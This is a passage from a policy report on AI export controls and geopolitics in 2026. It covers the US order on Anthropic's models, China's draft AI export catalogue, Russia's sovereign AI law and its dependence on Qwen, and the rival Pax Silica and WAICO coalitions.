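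*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A request has less legal force than an order, but after 12 June any American laboratory had good reason to take such a request seriously.

### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

Export law developed around things that move from one country to another. When a customer in Berlin uses Claude, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only text crosses the border. The main legal question about the June order is whether this counts as an export, and the Commerce Department dropped the order without answering it.

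The department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* explains that the act lets officials privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The letter takes effect at once, with no public consultation. The department had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never to bar every foreigner from a product.

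The order could apply to foreigners inside the United States because of the deemed export doctrine. Under it, letting an Indian engineer study controlled blueprints in San Francisco counts as exporting them to India.

Rozenshtein finds that the strength of the government's case depends on what it was controlling. The case is strongest for the model's weights, which are plainly technology. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would instead affect Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. The company might need some of those employees to repair the safeguards that worried the government.

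The government could also argue that some of the model's answers are exports. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items, so an answer explaining how to build one might qualify. This would justify blocking the whole service, rather than just those answers, only if Anthropic's filters can't reliably catch them, which the two sides dispute.

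The weakest argument is that any use of the model by a foreigner is an export, because American export law has not traditionally covered foreigners who use software on an American server. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law was inadequate.

The chip rule of November 2026 also leaves the question open. BIS presents it as a rule about remote access, but it covers access to chips and servers. It requires licenses for the hardware itself, so officials did not have to decide whether a customer's use of that hardware from abroad is an export. Because the same rule removed model weights from the control list, the United States now appears to have no general export control on AI models. To restrict the next model, the government would need another private letter,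 a new rule or an act of Congress, unless the company agreed to the restriction.

### What the order cost the United States

The order's critics think it did more to drive customers away from American AI than to protect anyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the shutdown, under a licence that lets any business download and run it on its own machines. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its new model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

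Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence. But competitive models take a long time to train, so the order can have changed only when these models were released and how their makers sold them. They also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, where Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. That rise began long before June, however, and OpenRouter's customers had already decided to shop around. Sakana's slogan is better evidence of lost trust, because a company would not advertise freedom from export controls unless it thought customers had begun to worry about them.

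The order also threatened American laboratories' ability to use their own staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical employees at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of the engineers out of their own models. That conclusion is too strong, because many foreign-born engineers have become American citizens. But the order could still badly slow the country's leading developers even if they lost far fewer than 70% of their engineers.

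A future order would be less disruptive if AI companies could restrict access by nationality. The June order was so disruptive partly because Anthropic could only switch the models on or off for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls that establish users' nationality. Such controls would let a government exclude only foreigners, making an order easier to impose and to keep in place for longer. The controls would still have to catch people who lied about their nationality or borrowed an American's account.

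### China's draft controls on models

China began considering similar powers within weeks. On 7 July Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) says the talks covered open and closed models, including some unreleased ones. Officials also raised the possibility of treating leaks or theft of the technology as a national security offence. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says the options at that stage ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside the country.

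Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests a motive for restricting access. The American government had shown that it could influence who gets a model like Mythos, while Beijing had no standard procedure for blocking a release or choosing who may use a model. If a Chinese company published the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos, attackers could use it against China, or against other countries, which would then blame China. But Chinese models have spread abroad because they are cheap and good enough for many purposes, and Beijing would put that success at risk by cutting foreigners off.

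By late July the proposals had become narrower. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, summarising newspaper reporting, says Chinese officials were considering whether to stop foreigners from downloading model weights while still letting them use the models as a service. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* adds that people in the industry had warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls.

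On 16 October, Beijing published an even milder proposal, a draft revision of its existing catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with permission. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The catalogue is a routine instrument. The previous revision, the *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) from the ministries of commerce (MOFCOM) and of science and technology (MOST), added methods for making lithium-ion batteries.

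China's draft export controls would ban some AI exports outright. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, the ban would cover the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, AI agents built for defence, core government affairs or critical information infrastructure, and AI that writes and mutates malicious code. AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities, the ability at issue in the Anthropic case, would be on the restricted list, so exporting it would require a licence.

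China's draft rules would also require licences to export the largest general models. The threshold is 2 trillion parameters, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan Ho-him, Associated Press, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed it. A laboratory that kept a model just below the threshold could still need a licence, because the draft also covers models with certain world-leading capabilities.

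The controls have wide exceptions. In the Commerce Ministry's published answers to reporters (2026), a spokesperson said companies releasing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, issued almost as soon as they apply. So would companies that build and run their own data centres abroad, have chips manufactured abroad or do joint research using foreign resources. Technology that is already public would be exempt from the controls. In another answer, carried by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), the ministry said the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Selling access to a restricted model over the internet does not count as such a transfer, but installing the model on a customer's machines abroad does.

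The American order and the Chinese draft therefore put the border in almost opposite places:

| Way of reaching the model | American order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 (restricted models) |
|---|---|---|
| A foreigner uses it over the internet | Barred | Allowed without a licence |
| The company installs a copy on a foreign customer's machines | Barred | Needs a licence |
| The company publishes the weights | Did not arise, because Anthropic keeps its weights private | Automatic licence |
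| A foreign employee uses it inside the country | Barred until 26 June for Anthropic's staff using Mythos 5 | Probably allowed, since nothing leaves the country |

Each country's approach suits its own industry. American laboratories keep their model weights private and sell access, so a government that wants to keep foreigners from using their models has to restrict the service. Several leading Chinese laboratories publish their weights, so Beijing would have to act before publication if it wanted to keep a model in China.

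So far Beijing has adopted only a registration requirement. Since 16 October companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list, and they must keep doing so until the final catalogue takes effect. The ministry was still inviting comments on the list. Nine days later an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had been cleared to take their models abroad and that AI companies could continue their commercial plans "as usual", according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*.

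The Chinese controls barely restrict today's models, but they matter because they create a procedure for stopping releases. Beijing had no standard way to do this in July, and by October it had begun to require companies to come forward before releasing a model. If the draft becomes law, officials could keep a particular model in China by making its licence discretionary instead of automatic, or by moving that kind of model to the prohibited list. The ministry has said it will keep adjusting the catalogue. An AGI built with sensitive state data or for the armed forces would probably fall under the ban from the start.

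This weakens García-Herrero's argument that models will keep crossing borders that chips cannot. The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public, but a laboratory would need a licence from Beijing before publishing an AGI. Beijing's lenient treatment of open models in 2026 is weak evidence about whether it would grant one.

### Start-ups and researchers

Controls on models do little good if a rival can buy the company that makes them. The clearest case is Manus, a start-up whose Chinese founders had already moved it to Singapore when China ordered it and Meta to unwind Meta's purchase. China thereby claimed a say over a company that had left the country, on the grounds that its people and technology were originally Chinese. Founders who hope to sell to an American buyer may now be safest leaving China earlier, before they have built anything that Beijing could call Chinese technology.

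A government order can block or undo a foreign company's purchase of a start-up, but it is much less effective at stopping knowledge from spreading. Engineers from the two companies may already have worked together by the time a deal is undone, and a foreign company that cannot buy a start-up can still try to hire its staff.

Beijing may also restrict foreign investment. The July talks covered limits on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups, but the October draft, which deals with technology exports, omits them. Such limits would be easy to enforce against a well-known American fund but harder against one that invested through intermediaries. They would do more to stop foreign shareholders from influencing what a laboratory does with its models than to stop knowledge from leaving China.

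Travel limits on researchers are the hardest part of China's policy to confirm. AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent*, an unsigned blog post, describes a rule that extends existing travel restrictions to AI researchers at private companies. According to the post, neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek has commented. This is weak evidence for a national policy. Because China controls its borders, it could enforce such a rule against researchers still in the country. It could not stop those already working abroad from staying there, and the rule might persuade some of them not to return.

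China tries to keep its researchers from leaving, whereas the June order in the United States let foreign researchers stay in the country but denied them access to the model. The American method could do more harm to the country that uses it, because an ambitious foreign engineer would have little reason to join a laboratory whose best model might be off limits. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo, which found that over two thirds of top-tier AI researchers in the United States had trained abroad.

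### American proposals against Chinese models

American officials have also considered keeping Chinese models out of the United States. Debate intensified in July after Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) links this to the growing use of Chinese open-weight models outside China and to worry in Washington about how fast Chinese AI was improving. Some existing bans apply only to government devices, such as those Texas and several other states placed on DeepSeek's app in 2025.

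Senior American officials also threatened to investigate Chinese companies for distilling American models, which they called intellectual property theft. China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) responded on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026).

An analysis on the legal-affairs site Lawfare lists measures that American writers have proposed against Chinese laboratories. The Commerce Department could put them on the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The government could also impose financial sanctions or bring criminal charges. According to the analysis, the weakness of all these measures is that they restrict a Chinese laboratory's inputs but not the rewards it gets at home for producing strong models. Beijing's city government, for instance, runs a voucher scheme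 that helps pay for compute.

None of these measures would remove the weights of Kimi K3 from computers that already hold them. Sanctions might lead large American cloud companies and banks to drop Chinese models, because they have lawyers and a lot to lose. Enforcing sanctions against a programmer with a downloaded copy would be much harder, and they would not reach a hospital in Singapore.

It is also unclear how an import ban would help the United States in a race to AGI. Unlike export controls, which try to deny a capability to a rival, an import ban denies it to the country's own citizens. Reasonable arguments for a ban include concerns about hidden flaws in a Chinese model and about relying on a supplier that might stop publishing. But if a Chinese laboratory released a model better than any American one, American laboratories would want to study it immediately, and their government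 would probably want them to.

### Company bans and data rules

Companies impose some of the barriers around models. OpenAI cut off developers in China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms from China or other countries it does not serve. These bans are older than the June order and have lasted much longer. They stop an honest Chinese company from opening an account, but are less effective against one that disguises its location or buys access through a reseller. If American complaints about distillation are right, Chinese laboratories have been getting the models' answers anyway. Companies also have limited reason to search hard for banned customers, because they would lose the business of any they found.

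Data rules are older still. China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal and other important data inside the country. A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bars or restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia and four other countries. Both governments introduced these rules mainly to protect privacy and security, not to slow a rival's AI. The rules probably do little to slow it, since leading models are trained mostly on public text, which every large laboratory already has.

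Private data could become more important if developers come to depend on records that are not on the internet, such as hospital files, factory measurements or logs of people at work. Even if a rule keeps such records in the country, a company can train a model on them at home and then send the model abroad. China's draft catalogue would partly prevent this by banning exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data. To enforce the ban, officials would have to find out what data a laboratory had used in training, which they could not easily determine from the model's weights.

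## Russia's national AI and its dependence on China

Russia has far more control over how people use AI on its territory than over how that AI is made. A law in force since 1 September 2026 rewards Russian-owned models and lets the government reserve parts of the market for them. But most of those models began as Chinese ones, and they run on chips that Russia cannot make and struggles to buy. For now, this dependence means Russia does not have a third AI network separate from those of the United States and China.

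### The law of July 2026

The government's first draft, published in March 2026, would have regulated the whole field of AI. Lawyers, businesses and even state bodies attacked it as badly written, according to Kuteynikov and Popovets's *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (2026). Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the president's own council on civil legislation among the critics. In June it was replaced by a narrower bill that covered only large models and state support for their developers. The government also dropped the idea of banning foreign models, according to Kodachigov's *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (2026). Vladimir Putin signed the law on 26 July.

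The law covers general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters (roughly, weights), including foreign models offered to users in Russia. This threshold is low enough to include most of the language models that a business might use, including some that run on a customer's own hardware. China's draft export controls, by comparison, start at 2 trillion parameters and so cover only the largest models in the world.

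Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out the conditions for a model to earn one of two statuses, "sovereign" or "national". For either, the developer must be a Russian company in which the Russian state, or Russian citizens without a second nationality, control more than half the votes. The developer must process answers and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia. The model must also conform to Russian law and to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", which a presidential decree lists.

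A sovereign model must also be Russian at every stage, and its developer must be able to repeat the whole process, including training. A national model may contain foreign components under an open licence, as long as a Russian company determines its essential characteristics. These conditions cover who owns the data centre but not who made its chips.

Developers of sovereign or national models will get priority for state support and access to government data. They may also train on copyrighted works that are freely available or lawfully obtained. The bigger benefit is a protected market, because the government may decide where only these models are allowed. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as an example. Foreign models remain legal everywhere else.

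An exemption lets a system that already uses a foreign model on 1 March 2027 keep that model until 1 September 2032, provided that the system stores and processes its data in Russia (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*). This condition should favour Chinese models over most American ones. A ministry can run Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, on a server in Moscow, but it cannot do the same with ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's servers.

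The government has not yet issued the decrees that would put the two statuses into effect. The digital ministry published drafts for comment on 27 November and wants their main provisions in force on 1 March 2027, according to Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026). An institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences would test each model against the law and Russia's "cultural context". The ministry would then check the documents, the security services would have to agree, and a government commission would make the final decision. Kuteynikov and Popovets say officials plan to turn the decree's list of values into a benchmark, a standard set of tests.

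The drafts also require the developer of a national model to be free to retrain it, even in ways that change what it does. Open licences commonly grant that freedom, so this condition would probably not exclude models built on Qwen. Excluding them would leave the government with very few models to support.

### Where the Russian models come from

Most Russian developers build their models by continuing to train Qwen's weights on Russian text, instead of starting from random weights as is normal. Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, says in its documentation that it does this. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) quotes the company as saying that starting its Alice AI model from Qwen took "an order of magnitude less time" than starting from scratch. T-Bank, a large private lender, says the approach cuts costs by up to 90%, according to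 The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. T-Bank also gave its model a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces before the model processes it) better suited to Cyrillic, as the bank's Gen-T Team (2026) describes in *T-pro 2.0*.

Sber, the state-controlled savings bank, is the exception because it trains its GigaChat models from scratch, although its engineers describe the design as modelled on DeepSeek's. The origins in the table below come from the developers and from tests by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, as reported by bne IntelliNews. The last column gives each model's likely status under the law's definitions, since no model has an actual status yet.

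| Model | Developer | Starting point | Status it could seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat | Sber | Random weights, with a design modelled on DeepSeek's | Sovereign |
| YandexGPT 5 Pro | Yandex | Qwen-2.5-32B | National |
| Alice AI | Yandex | Qwen3-235B | National |
| T-Pro 2.0 | T-Bank | Qwen3-32B | National |
| Cotype | MTS, a mobile phone operator | Qwen-2.5-32B | National |
| BerryLM | Wildberries, an online retailer | Qwen | National |

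Russian companies can probably train large models from scratch, although the Russia Program, which is more sceptical about GigaChat, argues that they cannot. Novaya Gazeta Europe concluded that GigaChat was the only model in the table not built on Qwen, and Sber has published copies of the model saved during training, which outsiders can examine. Borrowing a published design is also very different from borrowing weights, because Sber still had to assemble the data, find the compute and make the training work.

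GigaChat has improved a good deal. In June 2025, *Import AI 417* (Clark, 2025) found that its open-weight versions scored significantly below Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and that the scores Sber gave for its private versions looked implausibly high. In Sber's results for the newer *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the model almost matched DeepSeek V3.2, averaging 60.1 on fifteen tests against 61.0. It did better than V3.2 on MERA, a set of Russian-language tests, but much worse on a test of carrying out tasks through a computer's command line, scoring 13 against 29. V3.2 was also no longer DeepSeek's newest model, as Sber's comparison of base models (models before the final stages of training) includes a version of V4.

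Sber claimed first place on MERA's public leaderboard in November 2025 for a GigaChat model that was still in training, according to Business Report (2025). The models built on Qwen have done less well, even in Russian, despite extra training in the language. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that they are absent from international leaderboards and well outside the top ten on both MERA and LLM Arena, another Russian ranking.

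Many Russian customers use the original Chinese models directly. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Yandex's models processed 54% of tokens (pieces of text) on the company's own cloud platform in the first half of 2026. Qwen processed 21.2% and DeepSeek 13.5%, which together is more than a third. If all of Yandex's models on the platform also began as Qwen, which is uncertain, then models built on Chinese weights processed almost 89% of tokens. Price and quality explain some of this demand, but Chinese models are also easier to pay for because sanctions keep many Western companies from operating in Russia.

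### The shortage of chips

Russia depends on China less for chips than for models, mainly because China has few chips to spare. Before 2022, TSMC in Taiwan made Russia's own Elbrus and Baikal processors. It suspended shipments after the invasion of Ukraine, leaving more than 300,000 finished or partly finished Baikal processors in Taiwan. The Russia Program says Moscow then looked into using the Chinese manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong, but they were unwilling to make Russian chips because they feared American sanctions. The United States can therefore obstruct chip supplies between China and Russia.

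Russian developers now train on Chinese accelerators and on Western ones that they bought before the export controls or smuggled in later. Both sources of Western chips are shrinking. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Russia's imports of graphics processors and other AI-related chips in 2024 were 84% below their pre-war level, though the figure omits some shipments through third countries. Grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe. Meanwhile, demand has risen. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* reports that the use of graphics processors on Russian clouds grew 507% in the year to the first half of 2026.

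In May 2026 Sber said it was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat. It may wait years, because Chinese manufacturers serve domestic customers first. Russia's own AI accelerators, from Baikal, should appear in 2029 or 2030, and their specifications already trail those of Nvidia's latest products.

No reliable estimate of Russia's total AI compute seems to exist. bne IntelliNews puts the capacity of all Russian data centres at 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, and The Russia Program puts it at 2.6 gigawatts, but most of that capacity probably does ordinary computing. A single American campus near Memphis already runs at 1.3 gigawatts. All Russian companies together have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion to buy AI hardware, while Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned at least $635 billion of capital spending for 2026. The American figure is at least 250 times as large, though this comparison is rougher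 because it includes buildings and much else.

Russian specialists estimated in December 2025 that Russia was three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. GigaChat's near parity with DeepSeek V3.2 suggests a shorter lag in some skills, but Russia would need far more compute to keep up as models grow.

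Russia's military AI also depends on foreign parts, but few of them are Chinese. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* examined 705 AI-relevant components in Russian systems. American firms accounted for 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory hardware, while China supplied less than 9% of all the components. Small commercial chips are much easier to smuggle than racks of accelerators, so sanctions that hold back Russian frontier models may do little to prevent Russian drones from using AI to recognise targets.

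### Moscow's case and its critics

Moscow's argument for a national AI begins with 2022, when Microsoft, Oracle and SAP suspended deliveries and support within months of the invasion. That gave the government good reason not to run its ministries on a foreign company's servers, and the American order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed that even friendly countries could lose access overnight. Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister responsible for the law, also wants Russian AI to have "its own color" and to spread in critically important fields. Gateway House, an Indian think tank, argues that sanctions have made Russia more self-reliant, and points to a Russian medical AI platform in 2,000 hospitals, but does not regard Russia as a contender at the American or Chinese level.

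The "national" status makes sense as insurance against a cut-off. Nobody in Beijing or Washington can switch off a copy of Qwen in a Moscow data centre, and building on it costs perhaps a tenth as much as starting from scratch. But some officials claim much more. Sergey Boyarsky, who presented the bill to parliament, said China, the United States and Russia were the three countries in the AI race, though the spending figures do not support that claim.

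Some of the sharpest criticism comes from within Russia. Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch and lobbies for the industry, says the law ignores security, gives citizens almost no protection and cements a monopoly for Sber and Yandex. The companies she represents compete with Sber and Yandex, but the ownership and data-centre rules do favour large firms. *Inside Russia's "Sovereign AI" Plan*, published by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that even the state oil company Rosneft doubted in April that sovereign and national models were feasible.

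Others object to the political test. The Atlantic Council expects developers to censor more than the law requires to be sure of passing. It cites a 2025 study in which GigaChat and YandexGPT already refused to answer many queries. Models built on Chinese weights may also retain some of Beijing's preferred answers, so a Russian model could combine both governments' censorship.

Moscow can thus control which models a ministry uses, where they run and what they output about the war in Ukraine, but this does not bring it closer to building AGI. Its access to better models depends on what Alibaba and DeepSeek choose to publish and Beijing allows. If China stopped granting automatic licences for open models, Russian companies would keep the weights they already have. But every model in the table except GigaChat would lose its usual source of improvement, and Sber would lose a supply of designs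 to copy. Russia belongs to WAICO, the Chinese-led coalition, but would probably have little say in China's licensing decisions.

### Selling sovereign AI abroad

Despite these weaknesses, Russia wants to export its AI, and the new law makes promoting Russian models abroad a national aim. The Atlantic Council reports that in June Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chief executive, said the bank was focusing on governments in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that lack the money to develop their own AI. He admitted that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign models, but said they would be cheaper and easier to adapt to local needs.

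It is unclear how much control a foreign government would have over Russian AI that it bought. The Atlantic Council asks whether the buyer would get a copy that it could run and modify on its own machines, or only access to a service in Russia. A buyer with a copy and enough chips could keep using the AI if relations with Moscow worsened. If it only had access to a service, it would depend for updates, content filters and continued access on a Russian company, which is subject to laws that give the Russian state wide surveillance powers. The conditions for sovereign and national status also require the developer to process answers in Russia, and it is unclear how they would apply to a copy abroad.

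Asmolov (2026), in *The rise of AI sovereignty*, sees the spread of the idea of AI sovereignty as a form of "reflexive control", a Soviet term for leading others to choose what suits you. Russia gains when governments distrust American AI, but France and India want independence for reasons unrelated to Russia.

Sber's harder problem is that its own suppliers compete with it. Governments with chips and engineers can download Qwen, or GigaChat itself, instead of using a Russian service. Other governments would need somebody else's data centres, which Russia would struggle to provide because it does not have enough chips for its own customers.

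## The American and Chinese AI coalitions and the countries between them

Most countries have no company that can build a leading AI model, and the United States and China are each trying to organise them into a coalition. The American coalition, Pax Silica, is a non-binding agreement to protect the supply chains behind AI. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an international body with a founding treaty. The US government says its partners cannot take a serious part in both. Joining either coalition has so far shown little sign of changing which chips and models a country uses.

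### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 under Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists nine founders: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Australia. Ten more signatories joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. They included Kazakhstan, Germany and the European Union, as well as the Netherlands, which had taken part in the launch without signing.

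Members of the American coalition get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, and Washington encourages them to coordinate their export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*). Some observers call the group a "club" whose insiders could enforce choke points in the chip supply chain (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. In August the department also invited bids, worth up to $50 million, to build a system for verifying cargo, starting in Panama.

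Thirty-five countries signed a looser agreement, the AI Opportunity Statement, around the second Pax Silica summit in June 2026. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), its signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Signing did not guarantee them access to American models. The US order against Anthropic was still in force at the time of the summit and made no exception for citizens of friendly countries.

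On 15 November a smaller group, made up of the United States and nine partners (Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom), went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed to identify and protect sensitive technologies, such as manufacturing know-how, and critical infrastructure, such as ports and energy networks. They also proposed five working groups and called for stronger enforcement of each country's own protective policies. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, but a Chinese state newspaper still counted only nine partners on 25 November.

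### China's organisation

WAICO is a more conventional international organisation. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will be based. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation on AI and its global governance. The founders included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, as well as Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African states, which are listed in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

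Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed the agreement at the end of July. By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had just become the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation was not yet fully operational.

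WAICO's members hope for a say in setting AI standards, and Beijing is offering training. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026) reports that China will give developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. Even if the 37 WAICO members other than China took every place, they would average only about 27 each a year.

| | Pax Silica Declaration | AI Opportunity Statement | WAICO agreement |
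|---|---|---|---|
| Began | December 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Size | 24 members | 35 signatories | 38 founding members |
| Legal force | Non-binding | Symbolic | Treaty, which only China had ratified by early November 2026 |
| What it offers | Joint projects and investment | A shared policy outlook with Washington | A voice on standards |

WAICO is legally more binding than Pax Silica. But the United States has much more power over its partners than Pax Silica's legal status suggests, because it can refuse export licences for the chips they need, whatever they have signed. Apart from its minerals, China has much less to withhold.

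### Washington's demand that countries choose

In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Officials wrote that countries could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways", though the draft did not name China.

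It is uncertain whether the department sent the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when Washington planned to send it or whether officials would change it first. García-Herrero writes in a Caixin Global commentary that Singapore received a letter telling it to choose by August, but that is not official confirmation.

By October the State Department had told the Associated Press that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that promote a competing vision for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI (Fortune, *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs*, 2026). This may be milder than the draft, which ruled out membership in a conflicting initiative. The October wording could allow a country to join WAICO if it did little there.

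Beijing's official reply was restrained. Its embassy in Washington said the two countries should use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that AI "should not be owned by major countries". State media were harsher. Li Yong, of the China Society for WTO Studies, told the Global Times that Washington was drawing a "digital curtain" to split the world market. After the November declaration, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle".

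None of these replies includes a request for countries to leave Pax Silica. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, attributes the difference in tone to the fact that the United States already has a strong network of allies, while China has to court other countries to build one. He thinks this gives power to "swing countries" that could side with either power.

### Kazakhstan

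Kazakhstan is the clearest test of Washington's demand. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and three weeks later signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Reuters reported in August that it knew of no other country in both groups and that the second signature had caused alarm in Washington.

Kazakhstan has strong reasons to want ties with both coalitions. Its government has signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, to build a "data center valley". That is up to 40 times the proposed Pax Silica fund. Local officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. "We don't want this binary choice," says Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, who describes the country's position as very precarious.

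Expulsion from Pax Silica alone would probably do Kazakhstan little harm. Losing Nvidia's chips would do far more, since its data centre valley would be of little use without them. But punishing Kazakhstan would also harm the United States. Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals needed for advanced chips, and punishment could push those minerals towards China, while Pax Silica exists partly to reduce reliance on China for such materials. Kazakhstan's absence from the San Francisco Declaration is not good evidence of punishment, since most Pax Silica members were also absent.

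### Singapore

García-Herrero uses Singapore to argue that the American demand is unfair and unworkable. Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica, and she writes that the Trump administration assured it in May that joining would not oblige it to choose between the United States and China. She argues that banning Chinese models would severely weaken Singapore's economy and would fail anyway, because anyone can download the models.

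Her complaint that the terms changed after Singapore joined is fair. But her argument about models goes further than the draft letter, which covered membership in rival initiatives, not the software a country's companies use. Singapore had not joined WAICO by August, so it could meet the demand as drafted and keep using Chinese models. It signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, so it evidently considered membership in the American coalition possible.

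The November declaration could lead to a harder choice later. It defines critical infrastructure to include ports, communications systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them, and its signatories want to protect these from undue outside influence. A working group could decide that a Chinese model should not help run a container port. Such a rule would matter a good deal to Singapore, and officials could enforce it by inspecting a single port operator.

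### The European Union

The European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026, shortly after adopting measures to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) presents the two steps as compatible because international cooperation would contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty". But France called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026).

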